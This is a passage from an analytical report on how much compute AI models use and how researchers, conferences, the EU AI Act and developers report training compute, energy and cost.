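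A simpler approach is to track the least compute any model has used to reach a given score. For models from 2023 to 2025, scored on Artificial Analysis's index, this minimum fell roughly 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages across score levels. Ho and colleagues tried the same approach on their own index and got estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They considered this approach less reliable than their main method.

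One unusual model can distort such a series. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model with a usable compute estimate to reach one of the score levels, and it used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. The apparent jump in efficiency occurred because the series started with an inefficient model, not because training methods improved that much in a week.

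Matching an existing model is also easier than setting a record, because the developer knows that the goal is possible and can often train on that model's answers. The compute needed to match last year's best model can therefore fall much faster than the compute needed to build a better one.

A model that takes less compute to train can still cost more to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher on standard tests with about a tenth of the training compute. But each of its answers costs more, because it uses many more tokens to reason before answering, at about the same price per token.

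## How far cost reporting has been adopted

Researchers disclose more about the hardware they use than they did a few years ago, but few give enough detail for a reader to work out what a result cost. Companies that build the leading models publish the price of using them, but seldom the compute or energy used to train them.

The early baseline comes from *Green AI*, in which Schwartz and colleagues classified 60 papers from three conferences. The share aiming at better accuracy was 90% at ACL (language processing), 80% at NeurIPS (general machine learning) and 75% at CVPR (computer vision). If the conferences contributed equally, each percentage is based on only 20 papers. NeurIPS papers were less focused on accuracy alone than the 80% suggests, because 55% of them included mathematical results on efficiency, such as how many steps a method needs to reach a solution.

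Four years later, *On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined 20 common benchmarks from the website Papers With Code. It counted 2,662 papers reporting accuracy and 616 reporting an efficiency figure, such as running time, compute or model size. Of the 616, 480 were for ImageNet, an image recognition test. The other 19 benchmarks had about one efficiency result for every 13 accuracy results, and ten of them, including all five for question answering, had no efficiency results. Some papers may have contained efficiency figures that nobody entered on the website.

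### What papers disclose

Newer counts measure whether papers disclose their resources rather than whether they aim at efficiency. All three counts below used language models to search the papers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covered 13,921 papers from three related conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covered papers on foundation models from eight conferences. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (McGinness, Pagendam and Offner, 2026) covered all 5,285 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025.

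| Study | Papers | Information disclosed | Share of papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Language processing, 2020 | Type and number of GPUs | About 15% |
| Chen and colleagues | Language processing, 2025 | Type and number of GPUs | About 49% |
| Hao and colleagues | Foundation models, 2022–2024 | Number of GPUs | 16.5% |
| McGinness and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Computational cost in some form | About 40% |
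| McGinness and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Any environmental impact | About 1% |

Reporting in language processing more than tripled in five years. The low figure from Hao and colleagues, 16.5%, may be partly due to their search tool, GPT-4o mini. When Chen and colleagues tested the same model, it missed about a fifth of the GPU records that people had found. Correcting for that miss rate would raise the figure only to about 21%, so most of the gap in reporting was probably real.

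Some of the 60% of NeurIPS papers outside the 40% figure are theoretical and need hardly any compute, so not all of them withheld information. McGinness and colleagues chose their search model because it was the smallest of five models that agreed on more than 90% of answers for 200 papers. This agreement makes random errors unlikely, but the five models could still make the same mistakes.

Calculating a cost also requires knowing how long the GPUs ran, as well as their type and number. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for running times, numbers of runs or token counts in the hardware passages of 240 papers that reported using GPUs, and found some of this information in 38% of them. Since about half of all the papers in the collection named a GPU model, only about a fifth of the collection would give any indication of how much computation the work took. The true share may be higher, because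 some papers may mention running times outside those passages. The details came in so many forms that the team could not convert them into a common unit such as GPU hours.

Published figures can also be too low. Hao and colleagues surveyed first authors and compared their answers with the published number of GPUs for 140 papers. In 46% of cases the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, in 15% they had used fewer, and in the rest the numbers matched. Some authors said they had described only the setup that ran most of their experiments. Others may have left out GPUs used for experiments that never reached the paper. *Green AI* called for researchers to report the cost of development, which includes those experiments.

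### What conferences ask for

All three conferences in the *Green AI* sample now ask authors about compute. ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for the ACL conferences, includes the question in a checklist on responsible research. NeurIPS (2026) has a mandatory checklist and has added a separate compute report, modelled on a form CVPR introduced for its 2026 conference.

| Requirement | What authors provide | Who sees it | What happens if authors don't report |
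| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACL checklist | Model size, total computing budget and hardware | Reviewers and, since EMNLP 2025, readers | Acceptable with a reason; systematic gaps lead to rejection without review |
| NeurIPS checklist | Whether the paper gives the hardware, memory and time needed to repeat its experiments | Reviewers and readers | Authors may answer "no" or "not applicable" |
| NeurIPS 2026 compute report | Compute used, with some questions optional | Organisers, who do not use it in reviewing | No effect on the review |
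| CVPR 2026 compute form | Hardware and, optionally, the compute behind the main result and the whole project | Organisers; others see only combined results | Acceptable with an explanation |

The ACL question comes closest to what *Green AI* proposed, because the budget should include every experiment, not just the final runs. Authors without exact numbers may give an estimate. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the answers have appeared with each accepted paper since EMNLP 2025, and a misleading answer can lead to rejection. Reviewers can easily check that a paper contains a budget figure, but they have no bills or computer logs to compare it with, so a mismatch like those in the survey of first authors would normally go unnoticed.

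These checklists may have contributed to the rise in reporting. Hao and colleagues observed higher rates at conferences that enforce such requirements. But those conferences may attract authors who would have reported their hardware anyway, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

The ACL also hosts a policy document on efficient language processing, which a group of researchers wrote to reduce emissions from experiments. It consists of recommendations, so reviewers have no answers to check. Hershcovich and colleagues argued in 2022 that so few papers reported climate impact partly because efforts of this kind lacked simple guidelines for reporting it. They proposed a short standard card that authors could fill in even with limited information about their hardware.

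CVPR uses reporting mainly to study the field. The compulsory part of its form takes about five minutes and covers only hardware. Adding the compute for the main result takes another 10 to 15 minutes, and authors who report more can win awards for efficiency or transparency. CVPR hides the answers from reviewers so that the size of a paper's budget does not affect its chances. Six months after the conference, the organisers delete the link between each form and its paper, so readers cannot use the form to find out how much compute the work used.

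According to an attendee's blog post, *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), the combined results from the forms showed a strong correlation between the number of GPUs and acceptance. Laboratories with many GPUs also tend to have more staff and experience, so the correlation doesn't show that buying GPUs gets papers accepted.

### The EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation for new models. They have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Annex XI requires the documentation to include the compute used for training, the training time, and the energy consumption, which a company may estimate from the compute if it doesn't know the figure. Models under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

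The public does not see these figures, so outsiders cannot measure compliance as they can for conference papers. Companies provide the figures on request to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities, which must protect trade secrets. Businesses that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents, which covers the model's number of parameters but not its training compute or energy use. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine companies for breaches from August 2, 2026.

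The Act also presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires the developer to notify the Commission. But two models with the same total could differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that training a model to reason improves it far more per operation than general training does. For OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for the general training of GPT-4o. Regulators would therefore learn more from separate figures for each stage.

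### What developers publish

Developers usually report benchmark scores in the launch posts and system cards (technical documents) for new models, often at several levels of reasoning effort. They also publish prices per token and sometimes the number of tokens a model used. OpenAI went further with GPT-6.2 by plotting scores against cost. Customers need this information to choose a model, and they can check some of it against their own bills.

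Companies report training compute and energy much less often in these documents. Customers do not pay for them separately, so companies have little commercial reason to publish them. Google's energy figure for a typical Gemini prompt is an exception, but it excludes training.

Outsiders therefore have to estimate training compute when a developer doesn't report it. Epoch AI either counts the operations from the model's design and data or works from the hardware and how long it ran. It prefers the first method because the second usually needs more assumptions. If a company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and keeps them at 40% of that speed, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who guessed 20,000 chips at 60% would get three times as much, and the developer of a closed model may not have disclosed either number.

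In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability. Outsiders could therefore overestimate a new model's compute if they infer it from the model's capability using the previous year's ratio of compute to capability. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, their figure will be six times too high.

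If estimates of training compute are too high for the newest models but roughly right for older ones, researchers will underestimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Kaplan's statement shows the direction of the error but not its size, because a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations could have used 9 × 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁵.

Anthropic had corrected an outside estimate before, less formally. It contacted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, to explain that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Readers learned this only because Mollick had already published an article that gave a different impression, and he then added the correction in a note (quoted in Willison, 2025).

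The compute that closed models use to answer questions is just as uncertain. McGinness and colleagues suggest assuming that a leading closed model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, because the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about that many and has similar benchmark scores. At two operations per parameter, a million tokens would take 10¹⁷ FLOP. But similar scores are weak evidence of similar size, and if the closed model used 200 billion parameters, the actual figure would be four times as high. The researchers offer their estimate only as an order of magnitude.

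### Reasons for silence

CVPR let authors withhold their data for lack of time, proprietary constraints, competition or institutional policy. Lack of time is a fair reason for a small research group that kept no records during a project. It is less convincing for new projects, because software can record energy use as the experiments run. McGinness and colleagues released such a tool and reported that their own study emitted 2.49 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Lack of time is hardly a fair reason for large AI developers, since they have to plan and pay for enormous training runs.

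The lack of a common standard is a more serious problem. Hershcovich and colleagues cite a comparison of emissions tools that found substantial differences because the tools made different assumptions. Even percentages can be ambiguous. *A Systematic Review of Green AI* (Verdecchia, Sallou and Cruz, 2023) lists energy savings of up to 115%, but a system cannot save more than 100% of its energy. If that figure compares the saving with the new, lower consumption, the reduction was about 53%.

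McGinness and colleagues want every NeurIPS paper to state its carbon emissions. That would give readers a common unit, but the same experiment would have a lower figure on a cleaner grid. Reporting the type and number of chips and the hours they ran would be more useful, because readers could estimate compute, energy and rental cost from them. With the location, they could estimate emissions too.

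Companies have a stronger case for withholding compute and energy figures as trade secrets than for withholding them on security grounds. A rival who learns that a leading model took a fifth of the expected compute also learns that a more efficient method exists. The split between general training and reasoning could reveal still more about a company's methods. Security is a good reason to withhold the location and layout of a data centre, but a total in FLOP or kilowatt-hours would be of little use to an attacker.

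Regulators could also rely on outside parties to check how much compute a developer used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that compute providers, for example, could verify the total without disclosing proprietary details. This works best when the developer rents its chips. A company that trains in its own data centres, as Google does, has no independent provider to confirm the figure.

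Disclosure also lets researchers test whether good work depends on having a lot of computing power. Among language-processing papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their GPUs in full, Chen and colleagues found that the fifth with the most computing power had 84% to 90% of the total, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for factors such as topic and year, they found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citation rank. These results can help funders decide whether to buy more hardware for universities, but they cover only papers whose authors chose to report their GPUs.

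The trade-secret objection to reporting compute for closed models has lost some of its force. When Anthropic announced that outside estimates were too high, it told its rivals that they could reach the same level with less compute than they might have thought. Publishing a rounded compute total for each model would reveal somewhat more, but it would also let researchers correct estimates that may be several times too high.
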